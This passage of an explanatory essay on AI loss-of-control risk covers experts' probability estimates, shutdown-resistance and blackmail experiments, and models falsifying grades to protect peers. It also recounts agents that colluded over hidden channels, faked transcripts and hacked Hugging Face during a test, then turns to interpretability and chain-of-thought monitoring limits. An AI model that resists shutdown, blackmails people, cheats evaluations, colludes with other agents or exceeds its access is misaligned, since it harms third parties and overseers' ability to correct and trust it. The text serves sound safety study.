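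ten times as much. A list of stages also covers just one path. Carlsmith's leaves out gradual disempowerment by systems that never seek power.

Each of Carlsmith's probabilities is conditional on the premises before it, so his method allows for dependence between premises, and the objection is about whether people can estimate such probabilities well. Multiplying estimates can also make the risk look too high. Someone could list the things that must all go right for humanity to keep control, give each an 80% chance, and conclude that doom is nearly certain. Multiplication is most useful for showing where two people disagree. Thorstad, for example, criticizes the third and fourth premises, while Narayanan and Kapoor's case bears mainly on the fifth.

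Other estimates vary widely. In Katja Grace and colleagues' survey of 2,778 experts, the median answer for human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, said in December 2024 that AI had a 10% to 20% chance of wiping out humanity within thirty years. In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", a phrase that could include misuse. Yudkowsky and Soares consider extinction nearly certain if anyone builds a superintelligence with present methods.

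A forecasting tournament that Ezra Karger and colleagues held in 2022 produced estimates at the low end. The median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI specialists and 0.38% among forecasters with an excellent record on other questions. The two groups spent months reading and answering each other's arguments, but their estimates hardly converged.

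## What experiments and incidents with current systems show

Nobody has built the kind of system these estimates are about, but experiments and accidents with today's models can show whether some of the argument's premises hold on a small scale.

### Models that avoid being switched off

Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, reported in 2025 that some models sabotage their own shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a later version of the experiment with thirteen leading models. Each model received a list of mathematics problems and ran a command to fetch the next one. Partway through, a message warned that running the command again would switch the model off. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of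 runs.

The task gave the models a reason to resist shutdown, since a model that is off can't solve any more problems. When Palisade then told the models to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when told to comply even if this interrupted the task. Its resistance dropped to 2% when Palisade wrote that shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction".

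Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran a similar test and concluded that unclear instructions explained much of the behaviour. In the initial setup, its model Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted shutdown by immediately asking for the next problem in only 7% of runs. DeepMind counted any other action as a failure, even looking through the files, so this figure isn't comparable with Palisade's. Telling the model in advance to allow shutdown raised compliance to 84%. When the researchers explained that shutdown mattered more than the problems and told the model how to comply, it complied in all 1,000 runs. It also complied every time when they added that they would wipe it and replace it with a newer model. The same instructions eliminated resistance in o3 and a smaller OpenAI model, o4-mini. Gemini's written reasoning also supported the team's conclusion, as it often raised the possibility that the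 shutdown message was a trick or that getting round it was the real puzzle.

This is good evidence that these models don't put survival above their instructions. It is weaker evidence against instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals call for the same means. A model that disables a shutdown script to finish its problems is using such a means, whether or not it cares about surviving. The clearer instructions may have outweighed its reason for doing so. Such instructions work well when developers foresee the conflict and address it.

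Thorstad adds that the task involved no significant harm and that one study of one task can't support a broad conclusion. He also argues that the problem lies largely with Grok 4, which is true only when the models are told to comply. Without that instruction, o3 and GPT-5 resisted about as often as Grok 4 did.

Some other experiments are harder to explain by conflicting instructions. In 2025, Anthropic's Claude 4 read fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. In another version, Anthropic gave models no explicit goal, and the replacement system shared their priorities. Most still resorted to blackmail. Some wrote that self-preservation was critical, while others doubted the emails' description of the replacement. Anthropic's researchers could not tell how much of the behaviour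 came from a desire to survive, bad reasoning or suspicion of the set-up.

A group led by the Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song found that models also protect each other. Some models assigned to grade other models appeared to do so honestly when they thought people were watching, but falsified the grades or secretly copied the other model to a different server when they thought nobody was. Song told Fortune (2026) that the prompt did not mention protecting other models. A model can finish its grading whether or not the other model survives, so this behavior is hard to explain as a means to the assigned task. The models may be imitating the loyalty between colleagues described in their training text.

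### Cheating that spoils a measurement

In June 2026, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, tried to estimate how long a task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. The model cheated, and METR could not get a figure it considered robust. For example, a model that solves 50 of 100 tasks honestly and cheats on 30 more has a success rate of 80% if the cheating counts and 50% if it doesn't. Its true ability could be anywhere in between, because it might have solved some of the 30 tasks honestly if it had tried.

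The model was trying to pass, and such behavior can occur without anyone intending harm. Like the cheating on programming tests in Anthropic's training experiment, it supports the premise that training produces unintended objectives. It also means that developers may not know how capable a system is when they decide what to let it do.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents cheated on a much larger scale. An agent here is a copy of a model that works through a task by itself with software tools. Between 11 and 13 July, hundreds of agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August, the same day as an independent account, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR,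 and Ryan Greenblatt for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. In each task, an agent must use a particular flaw to break into a practice program and retrieve a piece of data, the "flag", as proof. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability and meant to isolate the agents from the internet and one another.

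Many of the tasks were impossible because the flaw offered no way to reach the flag. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another.

Agents with impossible tasks looked for other ways to pass. On 8 July, some of them discovered that they could leave messages for each other in an internal software store. About 1,200 agents eventually used the store to send more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. But they had also read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded from it that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI had never set up this check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flag.

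Instead, hundreds of agents worked on ways to deceive the scorer they imagined. One agent coordinated much of the work, sending out hundreds of assignments. Some agents tried to swap the practice programs for easier ones, while others tried to falsify their own transcripts. Another group looked for a way into Hugging Face, hoping to find records of earlier ExploitGym runs that would show how the scorer worked. On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that someone had left exposed on the internet. The next morning it found a way to make the company's servers release private data.

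About 700 agents then joined the attack. According to OpenAI, they gained administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's systems and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from the first compromised process to administrative access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

### What the agents were aiming at

Wijk and colleagues examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Most had several motives:

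| Motive for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring an opportunity | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the practice program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 of the 100 were mainly interested in the scorer and about 30 in solutions or earlier attempts. OpenAI says instead that the agents were trying to cheat by finding the solutions online. The two accounts differ less than they seem to, since a record of an earlier attempt could contain both an answer and clues about the scoring. The counts also come from an AI tool whose sorting the investigators didn't have time to check closely. Still, the scorer is more likely to have been the main target, because many agents were already confident that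 their task had no solution.

Nobody at OpenAI ordered the attack, and there is no sign that the agents wanted to hurt Hugging Face. In July, Fortune (2026) quoted an OpenAI employee as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The transcripts contradict the article's claim that the AI didn't know it was hacking. Agents wrote that Hugging Face was outside the scope of their task, and one justified continuing by writing, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

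Ethical doubts seldom made a difference. One agent refused to take part in the attack. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for data because it considered this manipulative, although the agents were already using a hacked computer. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

Learning about the scorer sometimes required an experiment that could ruin an agent's task or permanently crash the agent, and many agents volunteered. One had a large budget left but thought it had already spoiled its chance of passing. Under pressure from others, it agreed to end its run early and called the sacrifice "rational". But the agent that had devised this kind of experiment abandoned its own attempt at one minutes before finishing, because it judged the risk to its task too high.

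Omohundro's argument helps explain this behaviour, whereas a drive to survive at any cost would not. He argued that survival is useful to an agent only while it serves a goal, and an agent that can no longer pass the test has little reason to continue. But the goal of passing the test doesn't explain why agents took risks for others when they had nothing to gain.

### How training encouraged the behaviour

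The helpfulness towards other agents may have come from training. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The model learned to work with other agents through an official tool, and OpenAI believes this behaviour spread to unapproved channels. During training, agents sometimes found each other's notes in shared systems and began exchanging answers. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases became much more common.

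Training also rewarded cheating directly. In one task, an agent had to recreate software without seeing the original. It found a way to read the original, copied it exactly and received a reward. In another, the agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the site had no way to set one. It took control of the underlying system and changed the time there, which also earned a reward. OpenAI found that such behaviour increased over training runs that contributed to the model.

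These are cases of outer misalignment, because the score rewarded something the designers didn't want. They are stronger evidence for the argument's second premise than most laboratory results, since nobody was trying to produce a misbehaving model. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

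It is less clear whether the model had a lasting objective. In follow-up tests, OpenAI found that the instructions and surrounding software it uses in its products could make attacks on infrastructure more than 100 times rarer. This dependence on context resembles emergent misalignment, where the wording of a question can bring out or hide bad behaviour. Unclear instructions might fully explain the results of the shutdown experiments, but they can't fully explain what happened here. The ExploitGym instructions told agents to use only the intended flaw, and the agents discussed this rule at length while they looked for ways around it.

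### How people stopped the agents

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. Agents were leaving each other messages in May, and around 26 May an internal team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that they didn't need to stop it. On 4 July, heavy use by agents knocked out the software store. After finding that agents had taken over the store, OpenAI replaced it and restarted its tests on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

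Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July. The attack had already slowed because a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, had stopped running early on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues don't know why they stopped. OpenAI did not realise that its own agents might be responsible for the attack until 20 July, after an alert on 19 July about suspicious activity on its own systems. Also on 19 July, agents from a different internal model found keys left behind by earlier agents and used them to regain administrator access. OpenAI reported that it had shut down the whole family of research models by 23 July, but it found another copy still in use on 29 July.

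This bears on the argument's third premise, that nobody will be able to read a system's objectives reliably. The agents wrote down their plans in fairly plain language, so people could have found out what they were doing. But many transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments, so Wijk and colleagues had to leave much of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the attack. They found that it often adopted the agents' point of view too readily, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

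The transcripts were not fully reliable either. About 7% contained entries that agents had faked, though every case the investigators found was a small test. The agents said they wanted to fool the automatic scorer, and there was little sign that they were trying to deceive people.

### How close this comes to the predicted catastrophe

The incident follows the non-malicious route in several ways. The agents pursued a proxy, a pass mark, with great persistence. They acquired credentials, computing resources and internet access because these were useful, and they bypassed security checks in their way. The harm to Hugging Face was a side effect of trying to pass a test that had nothing to do with the company.

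OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that required an unusual combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages between agents. That combination may be rare, but Wijk and colleagues note that other companies' agents have also set up improvised message boards in other incidents.

But the OpenAI agents' objectives were far more limited than those the argument predicts. Each agent had a finite task and would have had little further reason to attack anyone after passing. The agents were also not superintelligent. They spent days trying to fool a check that didn't exist, and some crashed themselves in the process. Once people understood what was happening, they could revoke credentials, stop the runs and restrict access to the model. The incident therefore supports the premises about unintended objectives and harmful side effects much more strongly than the premise that people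 will be unable to correct a system in time. However, the slow response shows that being able to switch a system off is of little use until someone notices the need to do so.

Wijk and colleagues did not examine whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to address that question after future incidents, and to establish whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work.

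## How much of a model's internal computation can be decoded

The agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote down their plans, but a model doesn't write down everything it computes. It performs billions of calculations for every word, and an objective could shape those calculations without appearing in the text. Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to read the calculations and describe them in terms people understand. If they could do this completely, the argument's third premise, that nobody will be able to read a system's objectives reliably, would probably be false.

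### Why single neurons are hard to read

Developers can look up every number inside their own models, but it is hard to work out what the numbers mean. One approach is to interpret individual units, or neurons. Researchers have found neurons in some image networks that seem to stand for one recognisable thing, but a neuron in a language model typically responds to many unrelated things.

The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more features than it has neurons. A feature is then a direction, meaning a pattern of activity across many neurons, and every neuron takes part in many such patterns. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) demonstrated the effect in very small networks.

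Suppose that a layer has only two neurons but has to keep track of three subjects. It can give each subject its own direction, 120 degrees from the other two:

$$\text{cooking} = (1,\ 0), \quad \text{football} = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \quad \text{law} = (-0.5,\ -0.87).$$

To check for a subject, a later layer multiplies the activity by that subject's direction, number by number, and adds up the results. It treats a negative total as zero. If the text is only about football, the total is 1 for football and −0.5 for each of the other subjects, so the layer detects only football. The first neuron alone isn't enough to tell football from law, because it has the same value for both.

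The arrangement fails when several subjects come up together. With cooking and football, each total drops to 0.5. With all three, the activity cancels out completely. Superposition therefore works only if few features are active at once.

Real models have many more dimensions. The smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, represents each word by 768 numbers, and two directions picked at random in 768 dimensions are almost perpendicular. If $k$ features of equal strength are active in $d$ dimensions, they typically shift the result of the check for any other feature by about $\sqrt{k/d}$. In this version of GPT-2, the shift is 0.11 for 10 active features, which is easy to ignore, but it rises to 1 for 768 active features, which is as large as a real signal.

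Researchers can't normally count how many features share a neuron, because they don't know which features a model has. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) got round this in *Sparse Transformer* by building a small language model whose neurons have to specialise. They trained it on children's stories and let only the 8 most active of 8,192 neurons fire in each layer for any one word. To measure how readable the neurons were, they had GPT-4o-mini describe a neuron from the texts that activated it most, then use the description to predict which of 20 other texts would activate it. GPT-4o-mini was right 87% of the time, compared with about 60% for an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. Guessing would give 50%. The researchers then trained a layer of ordinary neurons to copy one of the specialised layers. Each ordinary neuron ended up mixing about 150 specialised ones.

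### What a sparse autoencoder does

A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to undo superposition. It is the kind of network with which OpenAI's researchers found the "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o. It takes the list of numbers $h$ that represents one word at one layer, turns it into a list of features $f$, and rebuilds $h$ from them:

$$f = \phi(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

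The encoder, $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $b_{\text{enc}}$, computes a score for each feature. The function $\phi$ then sets most of the scores to zero. Some autoencoders set all negative scores to zero, while others keep only a fixed number of the largest scores. The decoder, $W_{\text{dec}}$ and $b_{\text{dec}}$, multiplies each remaining score by that feature's direction and adds the results to get $\hat h$, the autoencoder's reconstruction of $h$.

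In the example with three subjects, a good autoencoder would have one feature for each of the three directions above. For a text with a strong football theme, where $h = (-1,\ 1.74)$, the encoder would compute scores of −1, 2 and −1. The function $\phi$ would keep only the 2, and the decoder would multiply the football direction by 2, which gives $h$ again.

Nobody gives the autoencoder these directions. It finds them in training, for instance by minimising

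$$\|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i.$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises the total activity of the features, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Without the second term, an autoencoder with many more features than $h$ has numbers could just copy its input, which would explain nothing. One autoencoder for GPT-2 has 24,576 features for the 768 numbers in $h$, and in one test about 74 features were active per word on average.

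Features come without names, so researchers, or now usually another language model, read the texts that activate a feature and write a label for it. Researchers can test the label by changing the feature's value. In 2024, a team at Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. When they raised its value, the model's responses constantly referred to the bridge and described the model as the bridge. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (Grindrod, 2026) cautions that such interventions are somewhat artificial because they push a feature far beyond its usual level and often stop the model from working properly.

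### Transcoders

A list of active features describes what a layer contains but not how the layer computed it. Each layer of a language model has two parts. Attention moves information between words, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the information at each word. A transcoder imitates the MLP. It has the same formula as a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict what comes out of the MLP from what goes in:

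$$W_{\text{dec}}\,\phi(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}) + b_{\text{dec}} \approx \text{MLP}(h).$$

Researchers can therefore remove the MLP and put the transcoder in its place.

Korznikov's team tested whether these methods find a model's real units, using a model whose units are known. They compared the directions each method learned with the true ones, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The transcoder averaged 0.71 and the sparse autoencoder 0.47. A match of 0.71 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, so even the transcoder recovered the units only roughly. The team had also given both methods the right number of features and the right number to activate at a time, information that would not be available for an ordinary model.

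Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed a version at Anthropic that covers a whole model at once. In their cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads from one layer but can contribute to the output of that layer's MLP and of every later one. If $a_k$ stands for the features at layer $k$, the reconstructed output of the MLP at layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat y_\ell = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to \ell}\, a_k.$$

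The largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from October 2024, has 30 million features. About 235 of them are active at each word or word fragment.

Cross-layer transcoders make explanations shorter. When the researchers asked a smaller model to complete an analogy about Croatia and Denmark, separate transcoders for each layer produced a chain of seven steps, all made up of features for Copenhagen. The cross-layer transcoder merged them into features at the first layer. But Ameisen and colleagues point out that the model may go through the longer process, in which case the shorter explanation is easier to read but less accurate.

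### Tracing an answer through the network

An attribution graph shows how features lead to one particular output. To draw one, the researchers first replace every MLP with transcoder features, which gives them a replacement model. For the prompt they want to study, they then add back whatever the transcoder got wrong, as "error nodes" that have no interpretation. They also keep the attention exactly as it was in the original model. The influence of a feature $s$ on a later feature $t$ is then a simple product,

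$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activity of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection. Suppose that a "Texas" feature has an activity of 3 and a connection of 0.5 to a feature that makes the model say "Austin". It contributes 1.5. If a feature for naming capitals adds 0.8, the total is 2.3. If the "Austin" feature needs a total of at least 1 to become active, removing "Texas" would switch it off.

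Even a short prompt can produce millions of such connections. A program removes those that hardly affect the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes but keeps about 80% of the explanation.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one case, the model completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have first identified the state as Texas, or it might have memorised a similar sentence. The graph shows features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". It also shows a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use both methods at once.

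A graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested its explanation on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, it gave an answer that wasn't a capital. They also replaced the Texas features with the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that Claude represents the state as a step on the way to the answer, since a model that had only memorised the sentence would have no such step to replace.

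Lindsey's team say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples in their paper are the successes, and even in these cases the explanation covers only a small part of what the model does. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's shorter account of the work, says that the researchers do not understand how models do most of what they do.

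### How closely the replacement matches the model

The replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on the prompt in question because the error nodes add back everything it got wrong. Without them, Ameisen's largest replacement for a small 18-layer model chose the same next word as the original on 50% of test prompts. That share would be higher on ordinary text, because the test left out words that the model could easily predict. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the transcoder's normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%, where zero would be perfect.

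Matching outputs also wouldn't prove that the two networks work the same way. To test whether they do, Ameisen and colleagues changed features in the replacement and made the corresponding changes in the original. The effects were fairly similar one layer later, but the differences grew with each layer, and the sizes of the effects could end up very different. The graphs also take attention as given, so they show which information moved from one word to another but not why.

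A feature's label is also of limited use if the feature disappears when a user words the same request differently. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this on five small open models. They listed the 20 most active features for a word, reworded the preceding text without changing its meaning, and listed the top 20 again. They measured overlap as the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one, so 1 means identical lists and 0 means no shared features. The table gives each model's overlap in the layer where it was lowest.

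| Model | Autoencoder, one synonym | Autoencoder, full rephrasing | Transcoder, one synonym | Transcoder, full rephrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0.37 | 0.12 | not tested | not tested |

GPT-2's autoencoder had the largest drops in overlap, 73% (to 0.27) for one synonym and 95% (to 0.05) for a full rephrasing. Eight or nine of the 20 features remained after the synonym, and about two remained after the rephrasing.

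These figures come from a search for the worst case, so an ordinary synonym would usually do less damage. Ladner and Althoff recorded the internal activity from each rewording and drew a box around the recordings. A program then searched the box for the point that shared the fewest leading features with the original. That point can combine the extremes of many rewordings, and there may be no sentence that produces it. In their most striking example, the sentence describes how someone could "culture" a sample with laboratory equipment. A search around the change from "someone" to "somebody" found a point in Gemma 2 2B at which all four biological features dropped out of the leading eight. A safety monitor that relied on those features would have missed the request, but the researchers don't show that anyone could write a sentence with this effect.

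The test is also limited by the size of its five models. The largest has 2.6 billion parameters, far fewer than a leading commercial model. Another limit is that replacing a single word changed GPT-2's next-word prediction in 21% of cases. Features should change when the model's prediction does, and the overlap can't separate those changes from errors in the autoencoder.

For this reason, Ladner and Althoff also measured the gap between the replacement and the model directly. They used formal verification to calculate an upper limit on the gap anywhere in the box. The gap was substantial and grew in later layers. They then retrained one of GPT-2's autoencoders to stay close to the model throughout each box instead of only at the original sentences. This lowered the limit by about 90% and cut the average number of active features from 74 to 14, although the autoencoder became slightly worse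 at reconstructing ordinary sentences. They could still prove for only two or three of the 20 leading features that no point in the box would displace them, though others may also hold up in practice. Ladner and Althoff think that much of the remaining instability comes from GPT-2 itself.

### Features at the edge of the list

*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) identifies a different weakness in attribution graphs, which can miss features that an intervention activates. Many sparse autoencoders keep a fixed number of features, such as the 16 with the highest scores out of 32,768, and set the rest to zero. Suppose the lowest score kept is 1.00 and another feature scores 0.99. If an intervention raises that feature's score by 0.02, the autoencoder keeps it and its activity jumps from 0 to 1.01, about fifty times the change in its score. An attribution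 graph holds the original set of kept features fixed, so it predicts no change in this feature's activity.

In five pairs of publicly available autoencoders, switching off one feature changed the next layer's list of top features in 74% to 89% of cases. Li measured errors on a scale where 0 is a perfect prediction and 1 is as bad as predicting no change. For the main pair, the standard graph had a median error of 0.74, which fell to 0.12 when he updated the scores and selected the top features again.

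The corrected graph, however, was worse at predicting how an intervention would affect the model's choice between singular and plural verbs. Li found an average error of 0.15 with the standard graph and 0.29 with the corrected one, while predicting no effect gave 0.24. The features that enter and leave the list imply a larger change than happens inside the model, and a change in the autoencoder's reconstruction error cancels the excess. Some of the apparent activity among the features may therefore come from how the autoencoder describes the model rather than from the model itself.

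Li worked with models of 70 and 160 million parameters. An autoencoder that keeps every positive score hardly had the problem. Li did not test Anthropic's cross-layer transcoders, which are an intermediate case. They have no fixed number of active features, but each feature has a threshold at which its activity jumps, so they might also be affected.

### Whether the features belong to the model

Researchers often judge an autoencoder by how well a language model can label its features. Heap and colleagues applied this test to untrained models with random weights. Ladner and Althoff report that these models' features scored about as well as those of trained models. A random network still responds differently to different words, so an autoencoder can find easily labeled features that correspond to particular words. Good labels are therefore poor evidence that researchers have found something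 the model learned. The result doesn't undermine evidence from interventions, because replacing the features for Texas with those for California in an untrained network wouldn't make it answer "Sacramento".

The features also depend on the autoencoder. Li trained several on the same layers of the same model, with different random starting points. Only about 20% of the feature directions from one run matched a single feature from another. Most of the others corresponded to combinations of features. Two researchers could therefore decode the same model and get different lists of its features. Both lists might be useful, but there would be little reason to treat either as the list of concepts the model really uses.

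In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team asked whether sparse autoencoders are any better than simpler tools at a practical task. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues describe how they tried to detect harmful requests from a model's internal activity. The simpler tool was a linear probe, which learns from labelled examples how to weigh the numbers in $h$ and computes

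$$P(\text{harmful}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}.$$

The probe worked almost perfectly, even on kinds of requests it had not seen in training. Detectors built from sparse autoencoder features could do well on familiar requests but were clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. The team decided to give sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

This is a fair test of one use of autoencoders, but it favours the probe in one respect. Training a probe requires examples of what it should detect, so somebody must already know what to look for. OpenAI's researchers found a toxic persona without looking for one when they compared GPT-4o's features before and after training on bad advice. DeepMind's team also found autoencoders useful for exploring data and noticing unexpected patterns in it.

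### Full reverse engineering or practical results

Results like these have divided researchers over what interpretability should aim for. Some want to reverse-engineer networks, ideally until they can explain all of a model's behaviour in terms of its parts. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind explained why they had given up this aim. They now choose a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, find a task on which they can measure progress, and start with the simplest method, using more complicated ones only when simple ones fail.

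The best argument for the pragmatic programme is that it helps researchers find out when they are wrong. A plausible account of features can go unchallenged for years if nobody has to use it, whereas the comparison with linear probes gave a clear answer. Simple methods are also often enough. DeepMind's team, for example, explained much of Gemini 2.5 Pro's resistance to shutdown without decoding its features. Even a complete explanation might not help. Lindsey and colleagues, who are much more hopeful about decoding, conclude that a faithful description of a model's mechanisms apparently requires an "overwhelmingly large causal graph". Nobody could read such a graph in full, so people would have to rely on other AI systems to summarise it, as the investigators of the Hugging Face attack had to do with the agents' transcripts.

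Leo Gao of OpenAI, who led the experiments on overoptimised reward models, defended the ambitious programme in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He argues that understanding the mechanism is most valuable when two explanations predict the same behaviour, for example when a model may be honest or only pretending to be. Lindsey's team write that the hardest step is often thinking of the right hypothesis, and some of their own findings surprised them. For instance, when Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a rhyming couplet, features for possible rhyme words can become active before it begins the second line, and the model then writes a line that leads up to one of them. A researcher could have confirmed this with a probe, but only after guessing that the plan existed and where in the text to look.

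A weakness of the pragmatic programme is that its measurable tasks are proxies. The method that best detects harmful requests, which researchers can collect by the thousand, may not be the best at detecting an objective that nobody has imagined. Audits in which researchers deliberately give a model a hidden objective are closer to the real problem, but the researchers still have to think of that objective themselves.

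Much of the disagreement is about where to spend effort, since Lindsey and colleagues also regard simpler methods as a useful complement to their own. They see a "very significant likelihood" that their graph-based method would currently miss computation that matters for safety, so failing to find a problem would be only weak evidence that a model is safe. On the evidence so far, the pragmatic programme has the stronger case for work on today's models. The ambitious programme matters more for the argument about loss of control, which concerns objectives that people haven't thought to look for. However, its methods can't yet find such objectives reliably.

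The ambitious programme can also train models to be readable from the start, rather than decode them after training. Gao and colleagues trained small language models in which most of the weights are zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections and people can follow them. Korznikov's model is another attempt at this. In 14 of 15 additional test cases, at most 50 of its neurons were enough to reproduce its prediction almost fully, and the median was 12. These neurons belong to the model itself, so the result does not depend on the accuracy of a replacement.

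Models with fewer active neurons are more readable but predict text less well. Korznikov's team estimate that reducing the number of active neurons per layer from 64 to 8 requires layers about 2.3 times as wide to make up for the loss. That would be a modest increase if it held for large models, but they measured it on five-layer models trained only on children's stories. Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep their models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, whereas leading commercial models have many billions.

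## Whether researchers can find out what a model is aiming at

Even a perfect list of the concepts active inside a model might not reveal its objective. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) decoded concepts from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 while it read the fictional emails in a version of the company's blackmail test. Before the model had written anything, these concepts included "leverage", "threatening" and "murder", but it did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs.

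Anyone who took those words for a plan would have mispredicted what the model did next. Concepts show what a model has noticed or considered, but to get evidence about its objective, researchers have to connect those concepts to its choices. They look for that connection in the model's written reasoning, in its internal activity, and in audits that combine both with behavioural tests.

### Reasoning that models write down

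The easiest evidence to get is the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts. It can be very good evidence. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, wrote down why they were doing it. But the chain of thought helps only if it reflects what determines the model's answer, a property researchers call faithfulness.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) tested whether models' chains of thought reveal the reasons for their answers. Models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer A. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably caused the switch, so a faithful chain of thought should mention it. DeepSeek R1 mentioned the hint in 39% of such cases and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 25%, so a researcher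 relying on those mentions would have missed the real reason for three quarters of Claude's switches.

The researchers also trained models in settings where a hint pointed to a wrong answer that earned a reward. The models learned to exploit the hint on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

These tests probably make written reasoning look less useful than it is for catching dangerous plans. A hint can sway an answer without any intermediate steps, but an attack on a company takes many. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other institutions, makes this argument. A model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much work it can do before it produces the next word. On a hard enough task, it has to write down intermediate results and read them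 back, and people can read them too.

An experiment by Gurnee and colleagues supports this. They suppressed the concepts that were most active inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 while it solved school mathematics problems. Its performance fell much less when it could write out its steps than when it had to answer directly, presumably because the written steps partly replaced the suppressed concepts.

Korbak and colleagues call this opportunity fragile because further reinforcement learning could make written reasoning harder to follow, and future systems might reason without words. They recommend that developers measure each model's monitorability, or how well an observer can predict its behaviour from its reasoning, and consider the result when deciding how to train and deploy it.

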